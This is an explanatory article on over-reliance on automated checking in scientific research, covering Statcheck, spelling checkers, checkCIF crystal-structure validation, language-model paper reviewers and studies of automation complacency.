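# Over-reliance on automated checking in scientific research

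## What automated checks do, and what they leave to people

An automated check is software that tests data, text, code or a proof against fixed or learned criteria and either reports problems or passes the item. Scientists use such software to recompute statistics, validate crystal structures, verify proofs, test code and, more recently, review whole manuscripts. They also use an older method, the sanity check, in which a researcher quickly tests whether a result makes sense, for example by plotting the data or estimating the size of the answer in advance. People over-rely on automated checks when they look less carefully than they should for the errors the software misses.

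Data can pass automated checks and still contain something a person would notice in a plot. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) describe a dataset they made up for their students. It held the body mass index (BMI) and one day's step count of 1,786 people, with men in one file and women in another. A validation script might confirm that every row holds two numbers, that every BMI is humanly possible and that no row appears twice, and recompute the means and correlations in the draft paper. The data could pass all of these checks, but a plot of steps against BMI, which takes one line of code, shows a waving gorilla.

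The script has no rule about the shape the plotted points form, so it will never report the gorilla. But it immediately finds two errors in the draft that nobody could see from the plot. The p-value is ten times too small, and the number of people is given as 1,768 when the files contain 1,786.

Yanai and Lercher gave students a dataset that included step counts and formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Some students were given three specific hypotheses about means and correlations, and the others were asked only what they could conclude from the data. Testing the hypotheses did not require a plot, and students who had them often skipped it. The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high in the group without hypotheses, though only 33 students took part (p = 0.034). A published reply, *The data-hypothesis relationship*, argues that spotting an irrelevant gorilla is a poor measure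 of scientific insight. That objection seems fair for discovery but matters less for error-checking, because real step counts would not form such a picture, and anyone who saw the plot would know that somebody had invented the data. The students had no checking software, however, so the experiment shows only that a narrow task can lead people to skip a quick look at the data.

### Terms

A tool's *coverage* is the kinds of error, and the share of the material, that it can examine. Valdez, Vorland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving open and rigorous science* that Statcheck, which recomputes p-values from the test results printed beside them, reads only results in the format of the American Psychological Association, so a wrong p-value in any other format is outside its coverage. Schulz, Barnett and colleagues (2022), in *Is the future of peer review automated?*, list programs that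 look for missing ethics statements, missing trial registration numbers, misleading bar graphs and citations of retracted papers. A set of such tools had by then screened more than 23,000 COVID-19 preprints. None of these tools could assess whether a study's methods suited its question or whether its data supported its conclusions.

Language models have since expanded what automated checks can do. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found more than half of 29 known errors in proofs or equations across 26 mathematics and computer science papers. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), AI agents that reviewed 72 student research projects reliably caught problems in code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. Such gaps are harder to locate than those of a rule-based program,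 because a user can look up what the program examines, but someone has to test a language model to find out what it catches.

A *miss* (or false negative) is a real error that a checker, human or machine, does not report. A *false alarm* (or false positive) is a report of an error that does not exist. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* gives a false alarm rate of about ten percent for the Black Spatula Project, which uses language models to look for errors in papers. To count misses, researchers often use a *planted error*, an error or signal that they deliberately put into the material. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives typical examples. One adds "(p = 0.08)" to a sentence that claims a significant improvement, although the usual threshold is 0.05. Another changes a statement that the training and test data do not overlap to say that they are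 the same.

The remaining terms concern people.

- *Automation complacency* is checking a machine's work less often or less closely than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A biologist stops opening sample images from each batch after the cell-counting software has run for a month without trouble, although a new microscope has just arrived.
- *Automation bias* is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves when making a judgement. A referee with good reasons to doubt a control group drops the point because an AI review praised the design.
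- An *error of omission* is overlooking a problem because the machine did not report it, as when authors leave a mislabelled axis in a figure that their manuscript checker passed.
- An *error of commission* is doing something wrong because the machine advised it, as when an analyst deletes a valid measurement that the software marked as an outlier.
- An *independent check* is one made without sight of the other checker's result. A second analyst computes the main estimate from the raw data before opening the first analyst's output.

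Complacency is hard to establish. According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. Some researchers infer complacency only after an error, which Merritt and colleagues find somewhat circular because it defines the behaviour partly by its supposed consequence. Others compare how often a person checks with an optimal rate. This is the better measure, since checking a good tool less often may be sensible, but calculating the optimal rate requires figures for how often the tool misses errors and how much harm an error would do, which few laboratories are likely to have.

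### When a tool reports nothing

A report without warnings may mean that the tool examined the work and found it sound, or that it didn't examine the part that is wrong. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through language models and two commercial review services. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. Litvak had deleted one paper's statements about preregistration (a public record of the analysis plan, made in advance) and about the reporting of all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that they were missing. An author who saw no complaint about undisclosed measures in those reviews could easily assume that the systems had checked for them and found no problem.

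People keep treating a clean report as a sign that the whole paper is sound, partly because it is good evidence about the errors the tool checks. Suppose that one paper in ten contains a wrong p-value, and that a tool catches 95% of these and never raises a false alarm. A clean report then cuts the chance of a wrong p-value from 10% to about 0.55% (0.005 divided by 0.905). Suppose also that one paper in ten uses the wrong statistical test, which the tool does not check, and that the two faults are unrelated. The chance of a wrong test is still 10% after a clean report. A bare "no problems found" makes it easy to assume that both kinds of error have become less likely.

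Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, measured this inference with news headlines. In one experiment, with 1,568 participants, some people saw a "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and no stamp on anything else. The instructions told them that an unstamped headline might be either true or unchecked, but 38.3% said afterwards that the unstamped headlines had passed a check. They would have considered sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% in a group that saw no stamps. When the researchers added a "TRUE" stamp to most of the true headlines, 16.0% took a missing stamp for approval, and participants were no longer more willing to share unstamped false headlines than the group that saw no stamps. Headlines are very different from manuscripts, and scientists may read a tool's output more carefully. But a missing warning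 is ambiguous in both cases, and the obvious remedy for both is to mark what has been checked and passed.

GitHub's tool status page gives the percentage of files in each programming language that its code scanner, CodeQL, has scanned. CodeQL counts a file as scanned if it processed some of the lines, so a project can show full coverage even if the scanner skipped long stretches of code.

### One hundred errors

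Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors, 70 of a kind that an automated tool checks for and 30 of a kind that it does not. The tool catches 95% of the 70. A person working alone catches 60% of each kind.

| Who checks | Covered errors left (of 70) | Uncovered errors left (of 30) | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, catching 60% | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Tool alone | 3.5 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Tool, and a person still catching 60% | 1.4 | 12 | 13.4 |
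| Tool, and a person now catching 20% | 2.8 | 24 | 26.8 |

If the person checks as carefully as before, they catch 60% of the 3.5 covered errors that the tool misses and 60% of the 30 errors outside its coverage, so 13.4 remain. If their catch rate falls to 20%, 26.8 remain, which is twice as many as with unchanged effort but still a third fewer than the 40 that remained before anyone had the tool. The number of uncaught errors outside the tool's coverage doubles from 12 to 24, which is nine-tenths of all those remaining.

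This is an improvement if every error does equal damage. But if an uncovered error does more than 2.1 times the damage of a covered one, the work has become worse, because the 12 extra uncovered errors outweigh the 25.2 covered errors removed. A wrong experimental design could easily do more than 2.1 times the damage of a mistyped p-value.

### When the total gets worse

The general condition for a rise in the total is short. Let *s* be the share of all errors that the tool catches, *h* the share that people catch without it, and *h*′ the share that they catch when they have it. Without the tool a fraction 1 − *h* of the errors remains. With it, (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*′) remains. The total rises only if the latter is larger, which is to say only if

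*s* < (*h* − *h*′) / (1 − *h*′).

In the example, *h* is 0.6 and *h*′ is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The tool catches 66.5 of the 100 errors, which is above the threshold. A tool that covered only 40 of the errors and caught 95% of those would have an *s* of 0.38, and 49.6 errors would remain, compared with 40 when the person checks without a tool. Under the formula, a tool that catches more errors than the unaided person did cannot increase the number that remain, even if the person stops checking altogether.

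These figures assume independence, meaning that a person is as likely to catch an error the tool missed as any other error. But real errors vary in difficulty. If the person's 60% is an average of 70% on covered errors and about 37% on uncovered ones, then about 20 errors remain, rather than 13.4, when the person uses the tool and still checks with full effort.

The assumption of independence fails badly among machines. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were worth 3.51 independent votes. Litvak's results show the same problem with errors in papers. If the eleven systems in the ranking had missed errors independently, at the rates Litvak observed, the expected number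 of errors missed by all of them would have been about 0.015 out of 100. The actual number was seven. Pooling still helped a great deal, since the best single system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93.

People and machines may notice different problems. In Nguyen, Hao and colleagues' *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who flags a paragraph has not necessarily caught an error in it.

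The condition also assumes that the tool is working. If it fails without anyone noticing, the person in the example catches 20 errors and leaves 80, twice as many as before the tool arrived. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this risk formally for an organisation that decides how much human skill to pay for. In the paper's illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, against 86.8% for the one with the weakest. But it also lets its staff's practice lapse, and when the checker first fails it detects only 21.5%, against 75.0% for the one with the weakest checker. These figures come from assumed values, not observation. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs money, so the loss does not depend on complacency.

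### Three questions, three kinds of study

Researchers can test whether a tool catches errors without human users, by running it on material whose errors are already known. They can plant the errors, as Litvak did, or collect papers with documented ones, as Google did. Planting errors lets researchers control their severity. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), detection generally rose as the errors went from subtle to blatant; the strongest systems found 57 to 73% of the subtle errors, and the weakest found under 5% of even the blatant ones. Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real ones remain, but they are of little use for measuring false alarms. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were right, because the papers already had faults before the errors were planted.

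To find out whether people check less because of a tool, researchers need to compare people doing the same task with and without it. Counting the total errors left is not enough, because the tool's catches hide the person's lapses. In the worked example, the total falls from 40 to 26.8, but the person's catches among errors the tool doesn't cover also fall, from 18 to 6. Researchers therefore have to count those errors separately. They can also watch behaviour directly. Merritt and colleagues describe eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed failures of an automated system had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, point to competing tasks as a reason attention drifts.

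The cleanest way to test whether a tool makes finished work better or worse is to assign it at random to some people and not to others. Judges who do not know who had the tool then count the errors in the finished work, including those that came from following its advice. This is easy with a spelling checker because every word has a known correct form. The errors in a research paper are seldom known in advance, so it is tempting to measure something easier. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a randomised trial at a machine-learning conference in which feedback from a language model changed what reviewers wrote in their reports. To learn whether the published papers contained fewer errors, someone would have had to check the papers themselves.

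## Checking statistics and spelling by machine

Statcheck is a free program that looks for wrong p-values in scientific papers. It finds a test result in the text, recomputes the p-value from the other numbers in that result, and flags the result if the two p-values disagree. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, gives the example "F(1,23)=4.5, p=.23". Here 4.5 is the F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and 1 and 23 are the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of groups and participants. These numbers are enough to calculate the p-value without the data. It is about .045, which is below the usual threshold of .05 for a significant result, so a paper with this line would report no significant effect although its test statistic shows one.

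The test statistic could be wrong instead. If the authors typed 4.5 when their software gave 1.5, then .23 is the correct p-value and their conclusion stands. Statcheck cannot distinguish these cases. Michèle Nuijten, who develops the program with Sacha Epskamp, gives a similar example in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, where an author who types a t-value of 1.5 instead of 10.5 seems to have made a dramatic error but has only made a typo. On Statcheck's website, the developers advise authors to find out which number is wrong by going back to their statistical software, which readers of a published paper usually can't do.

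### How Statcheck works

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe four steps in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*.

1. Statcheck converts the paper to plain text.
2. It searches the text for strings that fit the template of the American Psychological Association (APA): the name of the test, the degrees of freedom in parentheses, the test statistic, a comma and the p-value.
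3. It recomputes the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
4. It compares the two p-values and marks a mismatch as an inconsistency. If one p-value is significant and the other is not, it marks a "decision inconsistency" (in older papers, a "gross inconsistency").

Statcheck allows for rounding when it compares a reported p-value with the test statistic. A t-value of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of .055, which seems to contradict a paper that reports p < .05. But the authors may have rounded the t-value from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, so the p-value could be anywhere between .0498 and .0613. Since part of that range is below .05, Statcheck passes the result.

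Statcheck also makes a riskier allowance for one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction only and usually halve the p-value. If the user selects this option, Statcheck searches the whole paper for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds any of these words, it passes every result that would be consistent as a one-tailed test. A single use of "directional" in the introduction could therefore lead Statcheck to pass a wrong p-value in the last experiment.

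Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 psychology articles and extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 of them. About half of the articles with readable results contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained a gross inconsistency. Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, found almost the same rates, 49% and 12%, in thirteen linguistics journals. They also read the sentences around 164 decision inconsistencies to see whether the authors had drawn the wrong conclusion. In 132 of the 155 cases they could interpret, the text agreed with the printed p-value and disagreed with the recomputed one. Etemady and Roettger count all 132 as errors that could affect theory, which is probably too many, because the text would also agree with the printed p-value if that value were right and the authors had mistyped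 the test statistic.

### Results that Statcheck cannot read

Nuijten and colleagues tested how many results statcheck detects, using 49 articles from which other researchers had extracted the results by hand. It detected 775 of the 1,148 results, or 67.5%. Of the 373 it missed, 201 had an effect size or a similar figure between the test statistic and the p-value, and 150 were in tables. The developers now estimate that it detects about 60% of the significance tests in typical psychology journals.

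Böschen tested the limits of the template by giving Statcheck 187 short strings, each containing one made-up result. Statcheck failed to detect results with a semicolon in place of the comma, square brackets in place of parentheses, two spaces after the comma, or "n. s." in place of "n.s.". It also failed to detect results with typing errors such as "t(12)=1..2". This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding typing errors, because Statcheck skips any result it doesn't recognise, and some typos therefore keep a result from being checked. A spelling checker, by contrast, underlines unfamiliar words.

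One of Böschen's strings contained a correlation of 1.2 with a p-value of 3.45. Neither number can exceed 1, and a person who had taken a statistics course would probably notice. Statcheck left the result out, possibly because of a change recorded in its changelog. An early version sometimes misread t-tests in old PDFs as correlations and stopped with an error when the values were above 1, so the developers made the program ignore correlations above 1.

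Böschen also points out that Statcheck's output omits the results it couldn't read. The output is a table of the results it found, each marked as consistent or not. An author who reported ten tests may notice that the table has only six rows, but one who reported 98 probably won't notice that twelve are missing, and may assume the program found them consistent.

Böschen developed a competing tool, get.stats, which detected all 187 results. Because Böschen also chose the strings, the number of failures doesn't measure how often Statcheck fails on real papers, and the hand-coded articles are better evidence of that. But the strings do show which formats Statcheck cannot read. Many of these formats are reasonable, and authors who follow the common advice to report effect sizes may well put an effect size where it stops Statcheck from reading the result.

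The developers disclose most of these limitations. Their website lists tables, incomplete results, semicolons and square brackets among the common reasons the program misses a result. *Extract Statistics from Articles and Recompute P-Values* (Nuijten and Epskamp, 2026) still describes a program that searches for APA-style results by pattern matching. Version 1.6.1 came out on 26 October 2026. The changelog up to mid-2026 lists a new method of converting PDFs and better recognition of chi-square tests, but nothing that would let the program read tables or results with an effect size in the middle.

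### Corrected p-values

Statcheck also raises false alarms, and some of them started the best-known dispute about the program. In 2016 a project was using it to scan thousands of psychology papers and post the reports automatically on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research. Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist at the University of Kaiserslautern, received a report about his own paper. He went through it line by line in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016). Statcheck had read 86 of the paper's 98 tests and flagged 18, of which four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. A report on a second paper had one real mistake and 16 false alarms.

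Most of statcheck's false alarms came from a standard statistical correction. When researchers measure the same people several times, the usual F test assumes sphericity, which real data often violate. To correct for this, researchers multiply the degrees of freedom by a factor between 0 and 1, which leaves the F value unchanged but makes the p-value larger. They usually print the original degrees of freedom beside the corrected p-value and mention the correction in the text. Statcheck recomputes the p-value from the original degrees of freedom, gets a smaller number and reports an inconsistency.

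Statcheck flagged one result, F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053, because it computed a p-value of .038. The reported value was right. If the authors had replaced it with Statcheck's, they would have turned a correct nonsignificant result into an incorrect significant one, an error of commission. Statcheck can also miss errors. If authors forget to correct the degrees of freedom, their p-value matches the uncorrected ones and Statcheck passes it. Schmidt describes researchers on Twitter boasting of a "health certificate" because their papers had passed, and points out that in some designs a pass may be a reason to worry.

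Nuijten apologised to Schmidt for the false alarms and confirmed that the program could not handle corrected p-values. The 2015 paper had already acknowledged this, but treated it as a minor problem because only 96 of the 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of another common correction. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of about 800 papers on his own computer, though these were hardly a random sample. However, Schmidt later commented under a blog post by Nuijten that the developers' own follow-up study had found such corrections to be about 50 times as common as they first believed.

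The German Psychological Society also objected to the PubPeer reports. According to the developers' reply, *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016), the society's first concern was the lack of figures for Statcheck's sensitivity (the share of real errors that it flags) and specificity (the share of correct results that it passes). The publisher PsychOpen, which adopted Statcheck for its quality checks, acknowledges that some of the reports were wrong but expects the tool to help authors who use it before publication. Schmidt agrees that it could catch some typing errors at that stage, and recommends checking every test by hand before running Statcheck.

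In 2017 the developers published a more detailed validation study, from which they and Schmidt drew very different conclusions. The developers report an accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings, while Schmidt calculates a sensitivity of 52%. The counts that Schmidt took from the study show that both figures can be right.

| What Statcheck did | Inconsistent results | Consistent results |
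|---|---|---|
| Read and flagged | 29 | 19 |
| Read and passed | 5 | 632 |
| Did not read | about 22 | about 413 |

The study did not count the errors among the 435 unread results, so Schmidt estimated them by assuming the same error rate as in the others, about 5%. The developers' figure covers only the 685 results that Statcheck read, of which it classified 661 correctly, or 96.5%. A program that never flagged anything would have classified about 651 correctly, or 95.0%, because most published p-values are consistent. Sensitivity is a better guide. Statcheck caught 29 of the 34 errors in the results it read, or 85%, but only 29 of about 56 errors in total. An estimated four-fifths of the errors it missed were in results it never read.

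A pass is good evidence for an author if it applies to a particular result. Fewer than 1% of the results that Statcheck read and passed were wrong, compared with 5% of all results. An unread result still has about a 5% chance of containing an error. A flag is weaker evidence than a pass, since 19 of the 48 flags were false alarms. These numbers are small, and the false-alarm rate will differ between fields and be higher where repeated measurements are common.

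### Two journals with Statcheck and two without

In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024), Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts tested whether published papers contain fewer inconsistent p-values when journals run Statcheck on manuscripts. They compared two journals that had adopted the program, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Their preregistered analysis covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 extracted results from before and after the change. Both inconsistencies and decision inconsistencies declined considerably more steeply in the journals that used Statcheck.

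Nobody assigned the journals at random, and an editor who introduces a statistics checker may well introduce other reforms around the same time. Nuijten and Wicherts call their evidence preliminary. Still, the program's use seems the most likely explanation for a sharper fall in exactly the errors it detects. The program is free and takes seconds to run.

But the study measures only the errors that Statcheck can detect. Böschen objects that some results may pass because the program doesn't recognise them. An author can correct a flagged mistake, but can also remove the flag by moving the result into a table or putting an effect size in the middle of it. An attempted correction can even make the paper worse. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the authors had typed 4.5 for 1.5. If they respond to the flag by changing the p-value from .23 to .045, Statcheck will pass a result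 in which both numbers are wrong. The study shows no sign that authors hid results or made false corrections, but its measure would count both as improvements.

The comparison also doesn't show how carefully the reviewers read. They may have rarely checked for inconsistent p-values even before the change. Nuijten told the Association for Psychological Science that reviewers could spot these errors but don't, because they are busy and few can see by eye that a p-value doesn't fit its test statistic. Before the change, half of the published articles with readable results contained at least one such error, which supports her account. If people were catching few of these errors, a tool that catches half of them is a clear gain.

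A reviewer who sees a clean Statcheck report might use the time saved to examine the study's design, or might fail to check whether the paper uses the right statistical test. The number of inconsistent p-values would fall by the same amount in both cases, so the journal comparison cannot show which happened.

### What a spelling checker does to proofreaders

Nuijten calls Statcheck a "spellchecker" for statistics. In an experiment on real spelling and grammar checkers, published in 2005, researchers measured flagged and unflagged errors separately. They asked 65 university students, about half of them graduates, to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, with the checking software on for 37 students and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that the software flagged, five correct passages that it wrongly flagged, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out".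 The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker readers by their verbal scores on university admission tests, then counted the faults left in each edited letter.

Both groups left fewer flagged errors uncorrected when the software was on, and the weaker readers improved enough to match the stronger ones.

The software's false alarms made both groups perform worse. Students followed its advice and introduced errors into correct sentences, and the stronger readers were no better at resisting it. Students had much less trouble with these passages when the software was off. Following a false alarm is an error of commission, like the one Schmidt would have made by accepting Statcheck's .038.

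The unflagged errors are the most relevant to over-reliance because the software could affect how many people caught only by changing how they read. Without the software, the stronger readers found far more of these errors than the weaker readers did. With it, the stronger readers left about twice as many uncorrected and did no better than the weaker readers. The weaker readers also did somewhat worse with the software on, but they had found fewer errors without it to begin with.

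The researchers suggest that good readers trusted the software and stopped searching for themselves. That is plausible, though the experiment counted errors and did not record where people looked or for how long. The coloured lines may instead have drawn their attention to the ten marked passages and away from the rest of the letter. Either way, people overlook more unmarked errors, but the remedies would differ. A warning about the software's limits might help people who trust it too much, but if the markings distract people, it would make more sense to hide them until the person has read the text once.

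The results also warrant caution because, after the division by reading ability and by software, each group had only about 16 students on average, and each student could miss at most five unflagged errors. The students were editing somebody else's letter for an experiment and had less at stake than authors checking their own paper. The letter contained equal numbers of flagged errors, false alarms and unflagged errors, regardless of how often each occurs in ordinary writing, so the results cannot show whether spelling checkers make documents better or worse overall. In a text full of simple misspellings, the software would probably still help a great deal.

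Statcheck's website and R package may cause less of this problem than a spelling checker, because authors run the program when they choose and get a separate table. Nothing on the page distracts them as they read. They could read the whole manuscript first and run Statcheck at the end, as Schmidt recommends. But the developers also offer a test version of a Microsoft Word add-in that checks statistics while the author is writing. The add-in is more convenient, but it would bring Statcheck much closer to the conditions of the experiment.

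### Language models that check whole papers

Language models can read results in formats that Statcheck cannot. In a student thesis at Leiden University, Pleunes built an AI-powered version of Statcheck and judged it good enough for practical use, with strong results in both detection and accuracy. A similar attempt to automate the GRIM test went less well, missing many of the cases it was meant to find. GRIM checks whether a reported mean is possible for the sample size. If 20 people answer on a scale of whole numbers, the mean must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 cannot be right. The mean, the sample size and the type of scale are often in different parts of a paper, and the model also had trouble determining whether the test applied to a given mean.

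The difference between the two results is understandable, because a p-value appears beside the numbers needed to check it, whereas the GRIM test requires some understanding of how the researchers collected the data. Schmidt's corrected p-values pose the same difficulty, because the sentence that explains the correction may be pages away from the result. A language model could in principle find that sentence, unlike a program that matches patterns.

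Two other projects use language models to look for errors of any kind, including faulty calculations, wrongly cited facts, bad references and errors of method. The Black Spatula Project is named after a widely reported paper on toxic flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils, which contained a simple calculation error. According to heise online, the project had analysed about 500 papers using models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, at a cost of between 15 cents and several dollars per paper. YesNoError had analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months. It runs several AI agents on each paper, each looking for a particular type of error, and combines their findings.

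That is far wider coverage than Statcheck's, but the projects' reliability is much less clear. The Black Spatula Project's false alarm rate of about ten percent is hard to interpret, because heise online does not explain whether it is a share of the flags or of the papers. It also comes from models that their makers have since replaced several times, and it does not measure how many errors the models miss. Pellegrina and Helmy (2025), in *AI for scientific integrity*, call tools of this kind promising but not yet accurate or reliable enough for academic assessment. The 2026 systems described in the previous section, including Google's Paper Assistant Tool, have been tested on known errors, so there is now better evidence of what such systems catch.

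Someone still has to confirm the flags. For Statcheck this is usually quick, at least for a paper's authors, who can compare the printed result with their software's output. Feldman (2026) also asks users of *effectcheck*, a newer R package that checks whether published results are consistent, to verify its findings independently. Checking a claim that an experiment lacks a proper control takes much longer and requires someone who knows the field. Steve Newman, who founded the Black Spatula Project, says finding these experts is its biggest bottleneck. YesNoError plans to pay reviewers in cryptocurrency, but people have yet to check most of the papers with suspected errors listed on its website.

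If each of the 37,000 papers that YesNoError checked in two months produced only one flag, and an expert needed half an hour to judge each flag, judging them all would take 18,500 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Authors who run such a tool on their own manuscript can judge its flags more easily because they know the work and have the data. But one model that Litvak tested in 2026 made about 70 comments per paper, and an author who receives that many before a deadline has a strong incentive to accept the easy ones and dismiss the rest.

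## Checking crystal structures by machine

Since 1997, crystallographers have had an automated checking program, checkCIF, which runs a long list of tests on the data file that accompanies a new crystal structure. The International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), which publishes the *Acta Crystallographica* journals, runs it as a web service, and many chemistry journals ask authors for its report.

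A crystal structure is a model of where the atoms are in a crystal. To obtain one, a researcher directs X-rays at the crystal and measures the intensities of the thousands of beams, called reflections, that leave it at different angles. Software turns these intensities into a map of electron density, and the researcher decides which element produces each peak. Then, in a step called refinement, the software adjusts the atoms' positions and vibrations until the calculated intensities match the measured ones as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is called the R factor. A low R factor is desirable, but it does not show that the elements are right, because electrons scatter the X-rays and atoms of neighbouring elements in the periodic table differ by only one electron.

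Chemists mostly use crystallography to confirm that they have made the compound they intended, so an error in the structure can mislead people who never look at the crystallography. In one case, researchers mistook an NH group for an oxygen atom in a natural product with anti-tumour activity, and several groups spent years trying to make the wrong compound.

### The data file and its tests

The Crystallographic Information File (CIF) is a text format from 1991. It holds the dimensions of the unit cell (the block that repeats to build the crystal), the crystal's symmetry, the position and vibration of each atom, the bond lengths and angles, and the R factors. Files from recent versions of SHELXL, a widely used refinement program, also contain the measured reflections and the refinement instructions, so others can repeat the calculation.

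According to the IUCr's *details of checkCIF/PLATON tests*, the program tests whether the data are internally consistent and meet defined standards. Some tests look for missing items, such as the size of the crystal. Others compare items that should agree, such as the number of hydrogen atoms in the formula and in the list of positions. A third group compares bond lengths, distances between neighbouring molecules and other features of the structure with what crystallographers normally see.

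The program reports each problem as an ALERT with a severity level. The examples below come from a lecture by Anthony Linden, an editor of *Acta Crystallographica Section C*.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious, needs attention | The symmetry symbol does not match the listed symmetry operations |
| B | Significant, may need action | The model leaves empty spaces of 130 cubic ångströms |
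| C | Outside the normal range | An atom seems to vibrate less than its neighbours |
| G | General point to check | The formula has 54 hydrogen atoms and the list of positions has 41 |

Linden (2013), in *Validating a small-unit-cell structure; understanding checkCIF reports*, follows one ALERT from message to response. One of four related lactams (ring-shaped amides) seemed from its crystal structure to be in a rare form with an OH group. For this structure, checkCIF returned a level B ALERT: "Hirshfeld Test Diff for O1 -- C2 .. 11.83 su".

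The Hirshfeld test assumes that two bonded atoms vibrate by about the same amount along their bond. Here the oxygen atom O1 and the carbon atom C2 differed by 11.83 standard uncertainties, and a difference of more than a few is reason to check the model closely. One common cause is a wrong element. If the model has oxygen where the crystal has nitrogen, which has one fewer electron, the refinement compensates by spreading the atom out, as if it vibrated more strongly. The map also had an unexplained peak 1.07 ångströms from O1, about where a hydrogen atom would be.

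Linden changed the OH group to an amine, which has nitrogen in place of oxygen and a second hydrogen atom. The R factor fell from 0.059 to 0.046, the unexplained peak disappeared, and no relevant ALERTs remained. The chemist then had to work out how a different compound had formed. Authors who believe that a serious ALERT is unfounded can instead add an explanation to the CIF for the editor and referees to judge.

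### Why journals adopted checkCIF

In the late 1960s, determining a routine crystal structure took several months. By 2007, a researcher could collect the data, solve the structure and submit a report within a day, according to Spek (2009), *Structure validation in chemical crystallography*. Ton Spek, a crystallographer at Utrecht University, develops PLATON, the program that supplies most of checkCIF's tests. The number of structures published each year rose from about 1,000 in 1967 to more than 35,000 in 2007, while the number of experienced crystallographic referees fell dramatically. Many of the new authors were chemists who used the software as a black box.

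Errors were common before journals had checkCIF. Harlow (1996), in *Troublesome Crystal Structures*, complained that journals were publishing a large number of incorrect structures, and that many of the mistakes were relatively easy to detect. Any claim that checkCIF made people careless has to account for the many errors that referees were already missing in the early 1990s.

Spek reports that automated validation has essentially eliminated some old errors, such as overlooked symmetry, from three of the *Acta* journals, while other journals continued to publish them. When Spek ran the tests on 35,760 structures that had entered the main database in 2006 and early 2007, they suggested a different symmetry for 384, or about 1%. Spek is describing his own program and had no controlled comparison, but computers can check symmetry well. Most major chemistry journals also required validation by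 then. Spek says their results were poorer because many of their papers appeared without an expert seriously inspecting the crystallographic data.

### Seventy falsified structures

In December 2009 the editors of *Acta Crystallographica Section E* announced that at least 70 of the journal's structures, mostly from 2007, were falsified. The papers came from two groups at Jinggangshan University in China, and their authors agreed to retract them. According to *Editorial* (Harrison, Simpson and Weil, 2009), these authors took a genuine set of measurements, usually from a compound already in the literature, and changed one or more atoms in the model. A copper compound could become a zinc, nickel or iron compound. They usually also altered the dimensions of the unit cell by less than 4% and deleted some reflections to make the copying harder to notice. One set of data produced 18 supposedly new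 structures.

Such structures could satisfy routine tests because the measurements came from a real crystal and most of the model was correct. Copper has 29 electrons and zinc has 30, so exchanging them hardly affects the fit. The R factors were generally worse than those of the originals, but not by enough to cause concern. Validation also checked each submission separately, so it would not show that two papers shared the same measurements.

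Spek found the first cases while testing new versions of the checking programs on back issues of the journal. Some structures produced unexplained Hirshfeld ALERTs and had unusual distances between the metal and its neighbours. A colleague at Utrecht, Toine Schreurs, had written a program that compares two files of reflections, and it showed that supposedly different compounds had identical data. The comparison was possible because the journal required authors to deposit their reflections, which most chemistry journals did not.

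Automated tests therefore did much to expose the fraud. Clegg (2021), in *Distortions, deviations and alternative facts*, credits careful validation with uncovering such cases, and argues that the amount of data behind each structure makes crystallography partly self-checking. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge with disappointment that the human reviewers had let through structures that were chemically implausible or even impossible. But co-editors had rejected many other suspicious submissions, which they took for isolated cases of incompetence or honest error.

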